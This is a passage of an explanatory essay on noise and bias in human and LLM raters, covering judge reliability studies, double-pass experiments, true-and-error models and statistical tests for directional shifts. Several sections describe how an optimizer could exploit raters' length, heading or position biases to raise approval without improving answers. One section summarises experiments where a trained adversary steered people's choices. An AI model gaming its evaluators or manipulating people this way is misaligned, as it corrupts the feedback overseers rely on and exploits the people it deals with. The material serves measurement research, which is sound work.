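In the last row, the feature varies within each item, so it appears as a presentation effect, with a variance component of 0.16, instead of adding to the differences between items. Because that component is a square, it has no sign, and the experimenter has to compare the two versions' average scores to learn which one the raters favor. If only some raters respond to the tone, the design also shows a presentation-by-rater effect. The design depends on the two versions having equal merit, which the scores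 can't establish.

### A reliable judge with a length bias

Kishore built a shared bias into the tutorial's data. In the simulation, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time. Three LLM judges each score every request for appropriateness from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 scores.

| Source | Share of variance |
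|---|---|
| Request | 67.5% |
| Request-by-model | 9.5% |
| Run and remainder | 6.7% |
| Model | 4.8% |
| Request-by-model-by-wording | 4.5% |
| Wording | 3.3% |
| Request-by-wording | 3.2% |
| Model-by-wording | 0.5% |

When one model scores the requests repeatedly with one wording, its scores agree closely (the median Krippendorff's alpha is 0.93). Another model or wording would rank the requests differently, which a test of only one of each would miss. The generalizability coefficient for one score is therefore only 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and four scores from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

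The table does not show that the simulated LLM judges reward length, adding 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Their average score also passes the usual tests of agreement with simulated human raters, with a correlation of 0.88 and nearly equal means. Kishore finds the bias only by subtracting the human scores from the LLM scores and checking whether the difference grows with length.

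The length bias makes the LLM judges look better at telling requests apart. Their request component is 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the humans. If length had been unrelated to quality, the bias would have added only about 0.05 (0.23²). Most of the increase comes from better requests also being longer, as in the case where the better half of the items had the confident tone. Comparing the LLM judges' scores with the humans' exposes the bias here because Kishore gave the simulated humans none. If real human raters rewarded length as much as the LLM judges did, the comparison would not reveal it.

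### Reliability coefficients that ignore the judge

With only one judge, a reliability coefficient may carry almost no information about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short answers to science questions by deciding which of ten points each answer would make, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each point was present. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that measures how far the ten verdicts on an answer tend to go together, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

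The judge was wrong on 4.72% of points, almost always in the same direction. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In simulations, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality, with the error rate held at 4.72%. The near match on the real answers was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered within answers, which kept the coefficient higher. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.47.

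### Shares of what?

A component's share of the variance also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges decide whether 141 AI responses from a demonstration set for the safety benchmark AILuminate were safe. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety score, differences between items 20.8%, item-by-judge differences 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions less than 0.5%. Differences between items count as error here instead of signal because Messing was estimating the average. Random variation between runs was large for a single item but nearly vanished from the average.

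*CyclicJudge* shows how much this choice matters. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, then had the same models score all the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance components were 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for repeated answers, 0.339 for judges and 0.564 for everything else. Judges account for 21% of the variance in a single score. But if one judge scores one answer to each question, averaging over the 80 questions divides every component except the judge's by 80, so the judge accounts for about 96% of the variance in that average.

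That percentage overstates the problem for anyone who only wants to rank models. Zhu and colleagues fit the components separately for each model, so the judge component includes general leniency, which cancels out if the same judge scores every model. The paper's average scores suggest that general leniency accounts for about 60% of the judge variance on MT-Bench. The other 40% comes from judges being more lenient toward some models than others, which can change the ranking. Qwen 2.5 finished last by the panel's average but tied for first when it judged itself.

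The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With a single judge, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time at five scores per question, and still about 50% of the time at 50 scores. With rotation, it differed 20% of the time at five scores per question. But rotation only brings the result closer to the panel's average. Zhu and colleagues state that this average includes any bias the whole panel shares, and that their model leaves interactions, such as one judge's leniency on reasoning questions only, in the residual.

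Messing's results on confidence intervals have the same limit. One set of results used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. An ordinary 95% interval based on one judge and one wording covered the target reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around that judge's average rather than the target. Adding the variance from judges and wordings kept coverage at 95% or above. But the target was the average of three judges and five wordings, so an interval could cover it every time and still miss the truth if the judges shared a bias. Messing treats a judge's correctness as a separate question that needs outside evidence. The human votes provided some, since averaging the panel's scores raised agreement with them from 67.0% to 72.5%.

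### Why more items don't remove judge error

Benchmarks compare AI systems, so the signal is the variance between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates what happens when a single judge scores more and more items. The judge's leniency cancels out, and errors tied to particular items shrink as items are added. The judge's lasting preferences for particular systems do not shrink at all. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

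system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

To measure the ceiling, Anand had nine LLM judges score answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) three times each on a scale from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, one judge's reliability was 0.463 with 30 items and could not exceed 0.600 with any number of items. The panel included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798, so it depends on which judges the researcher considers acceptable. Near the ceiling, each extra item adds very little reliability. With MT-Bench's own instructions and scale, two judges with 30 items each reached a reliability of 0.75, and a single judge needed 77 items to match them.

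Anand repeated each judgment three times to separate random variation between runs (occasion noise) from a judge's lasting reaction to one system's answer to one item. At first, the service that relayed the requests returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats. If this had gone uncorrected, measured occasion noise would have been zero. This is a more serious version of the problem with order in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, because these repeats weren't new judgments at all.

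The ceiling rises almost to 1 when judges choose between two answers instead of scoring one. Anand compared a dozen systems with a fixed rival, using four judges and showing every pair in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000.

But crossing order with content also showed that systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. This advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Analyzing only the comparisons in which the system's answer came first gave an even higher ceiling, 0.996, though the difference is well within the margin of error. With the order fixed, the analysis had no separate term for the advantage of coming first, and the part of that advantage shared by all systems could not affect any variance component.

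On the public benchmarks, length accounts for 13 to 17% of the variance between systems, and Anand concludes that the benchmarks count some verbosity as quality. That is plausible, but Anand did not vary length independently of content, and better systems may also write longer answers for good reasons, as the better writers did in Kishore's simulation. Whatever the cause, variance associated with length raises the ceiling if the judges agree about it.

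Higher reliability brought only limited gains in accuracy on an older set of expert-rated summaries. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement with the experts' ranking, rose from 0.596 to 0.710 and was flat over the last four designs tested.

### Known answers make bias measurable

When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure bias² directly. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Hägele, Gema and colleagues did this for AI models' own errors to learn whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving incoherently. They usually collected at least 30 responses to each question, split the error into bias² and variance, and defined *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total.

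The models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were among the leading ones in summer 2025. On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others. Averaging several of o4-mini's responses to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of responses but did not change the bias.

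Bias in this sense can occur without a directional shift. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with three measures of error, and the Brier score is one that is easy to work out by hand. It gives the chosen option a 1 and every other option a 0, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer coded the same way. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias². A model that chooses among four options at random has an average error of 1.5, of which 0.75 is variance and 0.75 is bias², because its average answer is not the correct one. Yet an optimizer could not steer this second model, because its choices are random.

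Bias² also adds up errors question by question, so it could be the same for a model that is consistently wrong on 50 questions for 50 unrelated reasons and one that is wrong on all 50 because it always picks the longest option. A researcher would still have to vary features such as length to find a cause that an optimizer could exploit.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with correct answers, unit tests or a mathematical objective, and avoided LLM judges so that their measurements would be unbiased. In their summary, they list the need for such targets as a limitation. Many questions for raters have no such target, and training often uses the raters' verdicts as the target. The researchers therefore split bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. If all the raters preferred longer answers, that preference would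 belong to the second part. The researchers believe this part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that where objectives are poorly specified, it would come to dominate as models become more capable.

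## How much of the apparent randomness is predictable?

Perception researchers have used the double-pass method for decades to measure how much of the variation in people's responses is repeatable. A person responds to a series of noisy images or sounds and later responds to exactly the same series, without knowing it is a repeat.

### The double-pass method

On a typical trial, a person sees two patches of random speckle and has to pick the one that also contains a faint pattern. A computer generates new speckle, called external noise, for each trial and stores it. On the second pass, the computer shows the same speckle again, so any change in response must come from the person. Researchers call this source of variation internal noise, and it includes everything from the irregular firing of neurons to a sneeze or a slip of the finger.

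In a typical experiment, people give the same response on only about three out of four repeated trials. Pressing buttons at random would produce agreement on half of them.

Self-agreement alone doesn't reveal the size of the internal noise, because people also agree with themselves when a task is easy. Take someone who picks the right patch 76% of the time. If the speckle had no influence, this person would be right on both passes 58% of the time and wrong on both 6% of the time, for a self-agreement of 64%. But a chance cluster of speckles that resembles the pattern will tempt the person on both passes, which pushes self-agreement above 64%. Without any internal noise, it would be 100%. Researchers therefore measure accuracy as well as self-agreement, and use the two figures to work out how sensitive the person is to the pattern and how large the internal noise is. (The calculation assumes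 that both kinds of noise follow bell curves and add together.)

Across 419 estimates from experiments on vision and hearing, internal noise averaged about 1.3 times the external noise. The ratio was around 0.8 for simple visual patterns and 1.7 for sounds. Variance is the square of the noise level, so a ratio of 1.3 means that about 63% of the random variation (1.69/2.69) comes from the person and 37% from the speckle. At that ratio, the person in the example would repeat about 71% of responses.

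Errors that come from the speckle are repeatable, and anyone who could choose the speckle could cause them on purpose. Features such as length and tone can cause similar errors in a rating project. But while a vision researcher has a complete record of the external noise in every image, nobody has a complete list of an essay's irrelevant features.

### Limits on predicting a verdict

Self-agreement also limits how well anyone can predict a rater's verdicts from the items. Imagine a predictor that knows, for each item, the probability that the rater will say yes. Its best policy is always to predict the more likely verdict. If that verdict has probability m, the predictor is right with probability m, and the rater's self-agreement on the item is m² + (1 − m)². Averaged over all the items, with α for self-agreement:

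α ≤ accuracy of the best predictor ≤ (1 + √(2α − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because 1 − m is never larger than m, so m² + (1 − m)² can't exceed m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. For the upper limit, solving for m on a single item gives the expression on the right. Its graph bends downward as α rises, so a mixture of steady and unsteady items always has a lower average accuracy than a set of equally unsteady items with the same overall self-agreement.

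The two limits correspond to very different raters. The examples below use the self-agreement rates of the people who compared AI answers (68%) and the fingerprint examiners who judged prints from different fingers (86%).

| Self-agreement | Items that give the lowest accuracy | Lowest | Items that give the highest accuracy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 36% certain, 64% coin tosses | 68% | All get their usual verdict 80% of the time | 80% |
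| 86% | 72% certain, 28% coin tosses | 86% | All get their usual verdict about 92% of the time | 92% |

Both groups had more than two verdicts to choose from, but with three options the same reasoning raises the upper limits only slightly, to 81% and 93%. Sampling error matters more for the first group, whose 95% interval for self-agreement ran from about 57% to 77%. The best predictor's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 87%.

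Real raters probably fall between the two extremes. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people chose between the same two gambles more than once. When the gambles had similar expected values, people reversed about 25% of their choices. When one gamble was plainly better, for example because it offered a higher chance of the larger prize and the same overall chance of winning something, two studies found reversals of only 2.4% and 5.5%. A set that mixes close calls with obvious ones falls partway toward the lower limit, though the verdicts on close calls need not be 50/50.

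An experimenter can ask an LLM judge the same question enough times that there is no need to work out limits on how predictable its verdicts are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9%. These equal the error rates of a predictor that always names a judge's most common verdict on a question, so it would be right about 86% of the time.

A rater can be highly predictable without being easy to steer. One who approves every answer with probability 80%, regardless of content, is 80% predictable but no easier to steer than the coin tosser described earlier. A rater who is certain about 36% of answers and tosses a coin for the rest has the same self-agreement but is only 68% predictable. Yet an optimizer that found what the certain approvals had in common could get this rater's approval every time.

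### When the repeats are not independent

The limits assume that the two verdicts on an item are independent and that the rater's probabilities stay the same between them. Memory breaks the first assumption. Suppose a rater tosses a coin for every item the first time, then on the second showing remembers and repeats 36% of those verdicts and tosses again for the rest. Self-agreement will be 68%, but nobody could predict the first set of verdicts with more than 50% accuracy.

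Noise that lasts for a while has a similar effect. Sanborn and colleagues report that the noise in people's estimates is correlated over time, so each estimate tends to resemble the last. A rater who gives two verdicts close together may be in the same passing mood or following the same line of thought for both, and will then look more consistent than they would over several weeks.

A change of standards causes the opposite problem. A rater who applies one strict rule on Monday and a different one on Friday may contradict a third of Monday's verdicts, even though anyone who knew each day's rule could have predicted them all. The limits apply to predictors that use only the rater's identity and the item, so a predictor that also uses the rater's state may do better.

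### Slot machines that return

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used hidden repeats to find out how much of people's seemingly random behavior depends on what they see. Participants played short games with two virtual slot machines, one of which always had a higher average payout. The computer dictated the first four choices in each game, so the researchers controlled what players knew about each machine. Players then had either one free choice or six. Trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile with six choices ahead, and players did this more often in the longer games. Earlier work treated such choices as random exploration.

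Each game came up twice, several minutes apart, with the same dictated choices and the same payouts. Wang and Wilson tested 80 students and excluded 15 who failed to do clearly better than chance by the end of the long games. The remaining 65 students each played about 65 repeated pairs on average. The analysis used only the first free choice in each game, when the information on the screen was identical both times.

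To interpret the results, Wang and Wilson needed to know how often purely random choices would differ. If a player picks the machine with the lower observed average with probability p, independently each time, the two choices will differ with probability:

2p(1 − p)

The chance that the two choices differ is the chance of picking the lower machine first and the higher one second, plus the chance of the reverse. At p = 0.2, it is 32%. If a player's choice depended entirely on the screen, the two choices would never differ.

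The benchmark is valid only if it accounts for some games being easier than others. Suppose half the games are so easy that p is 0, and the other half so hard that p is 0.5. Random choices will then differ in 0% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Putting the overall p of 0.25 into the formula gives 37.5%, so a researcher using that figure would wrongly conclude that the players were too consistent to be random. Wang and Wilson avoided this error by calculating the benchmark separately for each difference in observed payouts and each pattern of dictated choices, then averaging.

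Players' inconsistency was above zero but below the benchmark in both short and long games, whether or not they had seen the two machines equally often. Simulated players with only random noise matched the benchmark, which suggests that the method did not cause the real players' lower inconsistency.

Wang and Wilson then fitted a model in which a player chooses the right-hand machine if this sum is positive:

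payout difference + information bonus + side preference + stimulus-driven noise + random noise

The information bonus is the appeal of the machine the player knows less about. Stimulus-driven noise takes the same value both times a game appears, while the model draws new random noise each time. Stimulus-driven noise made up 14.25% of the combined variance of the two kinds of noise (95% interval 4.9% to 28.8%).

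Wang and Wilson conclude that at least 14% of the variability depends on the stimulus and at most 86% is random. (This 86% is a share of variance, unrelated to the examiners' 86% self-agreement.) The random share is an upper limit because it includes every influence that changed between the two showings, such as where the player was looking or what had happened in the previous game. Somebody with the right information might have been able to predict all of these. The fitting procedure also underestimates stimulus-driven noise. In simulations, it recovered only about 68% of the true standard deviation, and a rough correction would raise the stimulus-driven share from 14% to about 26%.

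But 14% is an estimate of the minimum, and the interval extends below 5%. Players may also have inflated the figure by recognizing a game and repeating their earlier choice, though this seems unlikely to have happened often among some 150 similar games in 23 minutes. The stimulus-driven part isn't necessarily a mistake either, because it includes any response to the screen that the model leaves out, such as favoring a machine whose last payout was high.

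Both kinds of noise grew by about the same proportion in the longer games. One explanation Wang and Wilson offer is that players gave less weight to the payouts. If the payout difference counts for half as much, each kind of noise has twice as much influence relative to it. A tired rater who gives less weight to an answer's merits might likewise become both more random and more susceptible to irrelevant features.

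### Noisy or just wrong?

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that neuroscientists attribute too much of people's variability to noise in the brain. They think a larger cause in complex tasks is that the brain uses a fixed but faulty method.

They give the example of a politician who gets approval ratings every week from two polling companies. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100. The best estimate gives the first company's figure nine times the weight of the second's, but the politician assumes the samples are the same size and takes a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate will typically be off by about 1.5 points and the plain average by about 2.6. The extra scatter looks like noise from week to week, but it comes from the politician making the same mistake every time. Given the same two figures again, the politician would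 arrive at the same estimate, so a double-pass test would correctly identify the mistake as repeatable.

Another of their simulations shows a weakness of the double-pass method. A simulated observer judges which way a striped patch is tilted, using a filter designed for stripes half as wide. Tiny random differences between pixels, which stand for noise in the eye, make the observer's responses vary 54 times as much as they would with the right filter. If a real observer with this kind of filter saw the same image twice, the noise in the eye would differ each time, and the response might too. The double-pass method would count this variation as internal noise, even though the right filter would remove more than 98% of it.

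A faulty method can produce both errors that repeat and errors that don't. Repeating exactly the same case identifies only the errors that repeat. Beck and colleagues argue from simulations that faulty methods matter more than noise, but the simulations can't show how much each contributes to real people's decisions.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) measured this with a card game. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards showing tilted patterns, at about three per second, and had to say which of two or three decks they came from. Each deck favored a different tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. Participants did worse than an ideal player, who would add up the evidence from all the cards, and the researchers investigated why.

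The researchers first ruled out poor eyesight as the main cause. It would explain the errors only if players' threshold for telling tilts apart were about 20 degrees, but a direct test put it at 2.4 degrees. Random slips in choosing a response didn't fit either, because the variability grew with the number of cards. In the first two experiments, they attributed 89% and 96% of the variability to how players interpreted and combined the evidence.

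A third experiment showed players every sequence of cards twice without telling them. Consistent mistakes accounted for 33% of the shortfall from ideal play with two decks and 37% with three. Drugowitsch and colleagues attribute most of the remaining two-thirds to imprecision in the players' mental calculations, and less than 10% of the total to eyesight and response slips.

They also showed some sequences with the cards in a new order, or with each card's tilt mirrored around the average for its deck. Neither change would affect an ideal player, because the total evidence stays the same. Real players chose less consistently than they did with exact repeats, so irrelevant features of the sequence were influencing them. The players gave too much weight to the last few cards and to cards that were close to vertical or horizontal. These two habits explained 72% of the consistent mistakes with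 two decks and 46% with three.

Most of the shortfall did not repeat, which counts against Beck and colleagues' view, at least for this game, but doesn't completely refute it. Some of the two-thirds could be small random errors that a faulty way of combining the evidence magnified, as in the striped-patch simulation, and repeating the cards can't separate these from plain imprecision. Beck and colleagues also expect faulty methods to matter most in complex tasks. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that adding a third deck made players less accurate without detectably changing the two-thirds share, but three decks are still far simpler than most problems outside a laboratory.

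### From cards and slot machines to text

The percentages from these games probably don't apply to people who rate AI answers. In the card game, the researchers could calculate the ideal response to every sequence, which is impossible for most essays. The slot-machine players had a reason to vary their choices, because trying the other machine could teach them something, but a rater has no such reason. Text also has many more features to respond to than four payouts do, which could make the stimulus-driven share much larger, as Beck and colleagues' argument about complexity also suggests. But a reader can notice different things each time they read a long answer, which would increase the random share. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

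The experimental designs carry over better. To use Wang and Wilson's benchmark, an experimenter could collect answers of equal merit and show each one twice to the same rater. Suppose the rater approves 70% of them. If every answer had the same 70% chance of approval, the flip rate would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Suppose the actual flip rate is 30%. Then some answers must have a better chance than others. The gap between the benchmark and the flip rate is twice the variance of the approval probabilities:

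0.42 − 0.30 = 2 × 0.06

The standard deviation of the chance of approval across answers is the square root of 0.06, or about 24 percentage points. For instance, half the answers might have a 95% chance of approval and the other half a 45% chance. An optimizer that learned what distinguished the first half, and reproduced it in every answer, could raise approval from 70% to 95% without improving the answers.

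The test works only if the answers have equal merit, since otherwise the rater may be recognizing the better ones. It also requires analyzing each rater separately. If one rater approves nearly everything and another almost nothing, their pooled flip rate will fall far below the benchmark even if neither responds to any feature of the answers. Raters who remember their earlier verdicts would also flip less often. The size of the gap between the flip rate and the benchmark does not show which feature is responsible or whether an optimizer could exploit it.

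To find the feature, the experimenter would need to compare changed items with exact repeats, as described earlier. Drugowitsch and colleagues had an advantage there because shuffling the cards in their game provably leaves the evidence unchanged.

### Training an adversary against human choices

Repeated items reveal that people's choices depend partly on irrelevant features, but an optimizer still has to find and use those features. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system to do this. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in ordinary versions of a task, then used reinforcement learning to train a second AI system, the adversary, to steer the simulated choices toward a goal. The adversary could practice on the simulation as often as necessary, which would have been impractical with human participants. Finally,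 they tested the adversary on new people.

In the first of three experiments, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary's goal was to make them favor one square, the target. Before each choice, it set whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictive network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

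The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when people were unlikely to choose that one. Small changes in probability, repeated over 100 choices, were enough to produce a large bias, so the adversary did not need to predict any single choice with certainty.

The adversary's tactics were specific to the kind of player it had trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the simulated humans to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the target 55.2% of the time.

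The second experiment tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and had no information about the current player's performance. People made an average of 11.7 errors with its schedule, about 23% more than the 9.5 they made with a random one. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. It could not put them all there, because a cluster of rare symbols would have made people more careful.

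In the third experiment, people played a 10-round investment game with the adversary. In each round, they could send it some of their 20 units, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than the random partner did. The same method can therefore steer people toward fair or unfair results.

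A later competition on the same kind of two-option task produced almost the same bias as the first experiment, though without a trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winning entry, an algorithm they designed by hand. It rewarded the target option in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and broke off the pattern whenever a player tried the other option. The 262 people who played against its two versions chose the target 69.8% of the time on average, and the result was stable across versions (70.4% and 69.2%). This makes it less likely that the 70% in the earlier experiment was a fluke, although it isn't a direct replication because the algorithm was different.

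The bias also cost the players money. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned an average of 28 rewards, while the rest earned 24.6. Players who rarely tried the other option missed many of its rewards, so it looked worse than it was and they had even less reason to try it.

People differ in how easily such schedules influence them, so individual biases can be far from the 70% average. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modeled how adversarial rewards affect choices in the two-option game and the key-pressing task. They classed 36% of people as resistant and could partly predict who was susceptible from behavior before the manipulation began (a correlation of −0.60 with one feature of their model).

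The reward experiments are a limited guide to how raters might behave. The adversary controlled what participants earned and what they could learn about their options, and many participants may have responded sensibly to misleading evidence. An AI system that submits answers to a rater doesn't usually have that control. The key-pressing experiment is closer to a rating project, because the adversary changed only the order of the items and exploited lapses in attention, which become more common over a session. The effect was small, about two extra errors in 350 trials, but the adversary had no information about the individual participant.

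## How can a directional shift be told from random flips?

The simplest way to tell a directional shift from random flips is to count how many verdicts change in each direction. Under stable conditions, random flips go from yes to no as often as from no to yes. A directional shift makes the counts lopsided.

Suppose a rater has a 90% chance of approving a certain answer each time it appears. The chance of a yes followed by a no is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of a no followed by a yes is 0.1 × 0.9, also 9%. The two chances are equal for any approval rate, as long as the rater is stable, meaning only that the chance of approving a given answer is the same on both occasions. They are therefore also equal across any mixture of easy and hard answers.

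This rater's flips balance out, even though the rater reverses 10% of approvals and 90% of rejections, because there are nine times as many approvals to reverse. Looking at the two rates separately can make this seem like growing leniency. Repeating only the rejected answers is also misleading, because every flip will then be toward approval.

Real flips can come close to this balance. In *Dominance and transitivity*, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2023) reports a study in which 220 students made each of four simple choices between gambles twice. On the first choice, 22 students switched in one direction and 19 in the other. On the other three, the counts were 22 and 14, 10 and 7, and 13 and 11. The totals were 67 and 51, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

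### A worked example

Suppose raters judge 200 answers twice with nothing changed. They also judge another 200 answers twice, first plain and then with added headings that don't affect the answers' merit.

| | No to yes | Yes to no | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exact repeats | 30 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 200 answers with headings added | 50 | 20 | 35% | +15 points |

The flip rates differ by only 5 percentage points, about the size of the gap's standard error (4.7 points), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet approval of the second group rose by 15 points, because 30 more answers gained approval than lost it.

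McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, ignores the 130 answers whose verdicts stayed the same and asks whether 70 coin tosses could plausibly split 50 to 20:

(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 = 12.9

Random flips would give a result above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 12.9 less than 0.1% of the time. The exact repeats give a result of 0. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift is about 7 to 23 points.

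When raters give scores, the experimenter subtracts each answer's score without headings from its score with headings, then averages the differences. If the average difference over 100 answers is 0.4 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15. The average is then about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would rarely produce.

With several categories, such as "first answer better", "tie" and "second answer better", the experimenter can test for marginal homogeneity, which means that raters use each category as often on the first showing as on the second. This test can miss a directional pattern if the changes cancel out. For example, if 20 verdicts move from "first" to "tie", 20 from "tie" to "second" and 20 from "second" to "first", the totals stay the same. Random flips would also have produced moves the other way, so it helps to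 compare the number of moves in each direction between each pair of categories too.

### Drift and memory

In the worked example, the headings always came on the second showing, so the second group would have looked much the same if the raters had simply grown more lenient. The exact repeats provide a check for this. If their flips had split 45 to 15 instead of 30 to 30, they would have shown the same 15-point rise without any headings.

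The exact repeats have sampling error of their own, so a more cautious test compares the two net shifts. They differ by 15 points with a standard error of about 5.6, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. This is weaker evidence than McNemar's test seemed to give, but it doesn't assume that the raters' standards stayed the same. (Counterbalancing the order of the two versions, as described earlier, would cancel drift.)

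Raters who remember their earlier verdicts flip less often in both directions. This doesn't make the counts lopsided on its own, but it hides part of any real shift. If raters repeat a quarter of their first verdicts from memory, a true shift of 20 points will look like 15.

### Opposite shifts that cancel

A feature can affect raters' verdicts even when the net shift is zero. Suppose half the raters like headings and half dislike them, and each half judges 100 answers. When headings are added, the first half's verdicts flip to yes on 35 answers and to no on 5, while the second half's flip to yes on 5 and to no on 35. Pooled, there are 40 flips in each direction, so McNemar's statistic is 0. Within each half, it is 30²/40, or 22.5.

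To find such effects, the experimenter needs to test for an interaction, that is, whether the effect of headings differs between groups. If nobody knows in advance which raters like headings, the experimenter can test whether individual raters' net shifts vary more than sampling error would explain, which requires many changed items per rater.

Shifts can also cancel across items. For example, headings may help a tutorial and hurt a letter of condolence. This protects less against an optimizer than cancellation across raters does, because a reward model's input usually includes the answer but not who rated it. The model can therefore learn to reward headings in tutorials and penalize them in letters, but not which raters like them.

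Changes over time can also cancel out in an average across people. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, had 102 students choose between gambles in repeated blocks of trials. Each block included two tests in which one gamble was better by a simple rule. In their last block, 29 students chose the worse gamble less often than in their first, 25 chose it more often, and 48 didn't change. Many of these changes may be random, since two tests per block give little information about one person, but the average alone wouldn't show how many people changed.

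### True preferences and errors

A rater who often chooses the worse answer may prefer it or may just make many slips, and counting the direction of flips can't distinguish the two. Birnbaum's true-and-error models, which Birnbaum and Wan used in the study described earlier, address this problem. In these models, a person has a true preference during each session but responds the opposite way with probability e, which is below one half. The person might misread the question, forget a detail or press the wrong button.

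When the same choice returns within a session, the two responses differ only if exactly one of them is an error. The flip rate therefore has the same form as the benchmark in the slot-machine study:

flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

At a flip rate of 30%, this becomes e² − e + 0.15 = 0, and the solution below one half is about 0.18, so the person reports the true preference about 82% of the time. The previous section's upper limit on accuracy in predicting a rater with 70% self-agreement is also 82%, because both calculations treat every item as equally noisy.

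Birnbaum warns that a "true" preference isn't necessarily correct and may depend on the instructions and the setting. In this sense, a rater who reliably favors longer answers has a true preference for them.

### Four invented people

Birnbaum and Bahra explain the method with four invented people who each complete 20 blocks. Every block contains two tests, each with a better and a worse gamble.

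| | Chose worse gamble twice | Once | Never | Share of all choices that were worse | Expected "twice" from error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 blocks | 9 | 9 | 33% | 2.3 blocks |
| Joe | 4 blocks | 4 | 12 | 30% | 0.3 blocks |
| Jill | 13 blocks | 6 | 1 | 80% | 0.7 blocks |
| Jake | 2 blocks | 16 | 2 | 50% | – |

Jane chose the worse gamble slightly more often than Joe, but her choices fit a person who always prefers the better one. Her nine inconsistent blocks imply an error rate of about 0.34. At that rate, she would make two errors in the same block 0.34² of the time, or in about 2.3 blocks out of 20. Joe was inconsistent in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11. He should almost never have made two errors in the same block, yet he chose the worse gamble both times in four blocks. By the model's estimate, he truly preferred the worse gamble in about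 24% of blocks. Jill's results fit a person who always preferred the worse gamble.

Jake's results don't fit the model. He was inconsistent in 16 of 20 blocks, more often than any error rate below one half would predict, and 14 of those 16 inconsistencies were in the same direction. A habit of choosing whichever gamble came first would produce this pattern, because the better gamble came first in one test and second in the other. In a rater who compares AI answers, that habit would be position bias.

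Two real participants had similarly lopsided results. Over 21 blocks, one of them chose the worse gamble 20 times in one test and 3 times in the other. Birnbaum and Bahra were unsure whether the model was wrong or the two tests weren't equivalent, since the better gamble had more visible advantages in the second.

### Real violations and apparent ones

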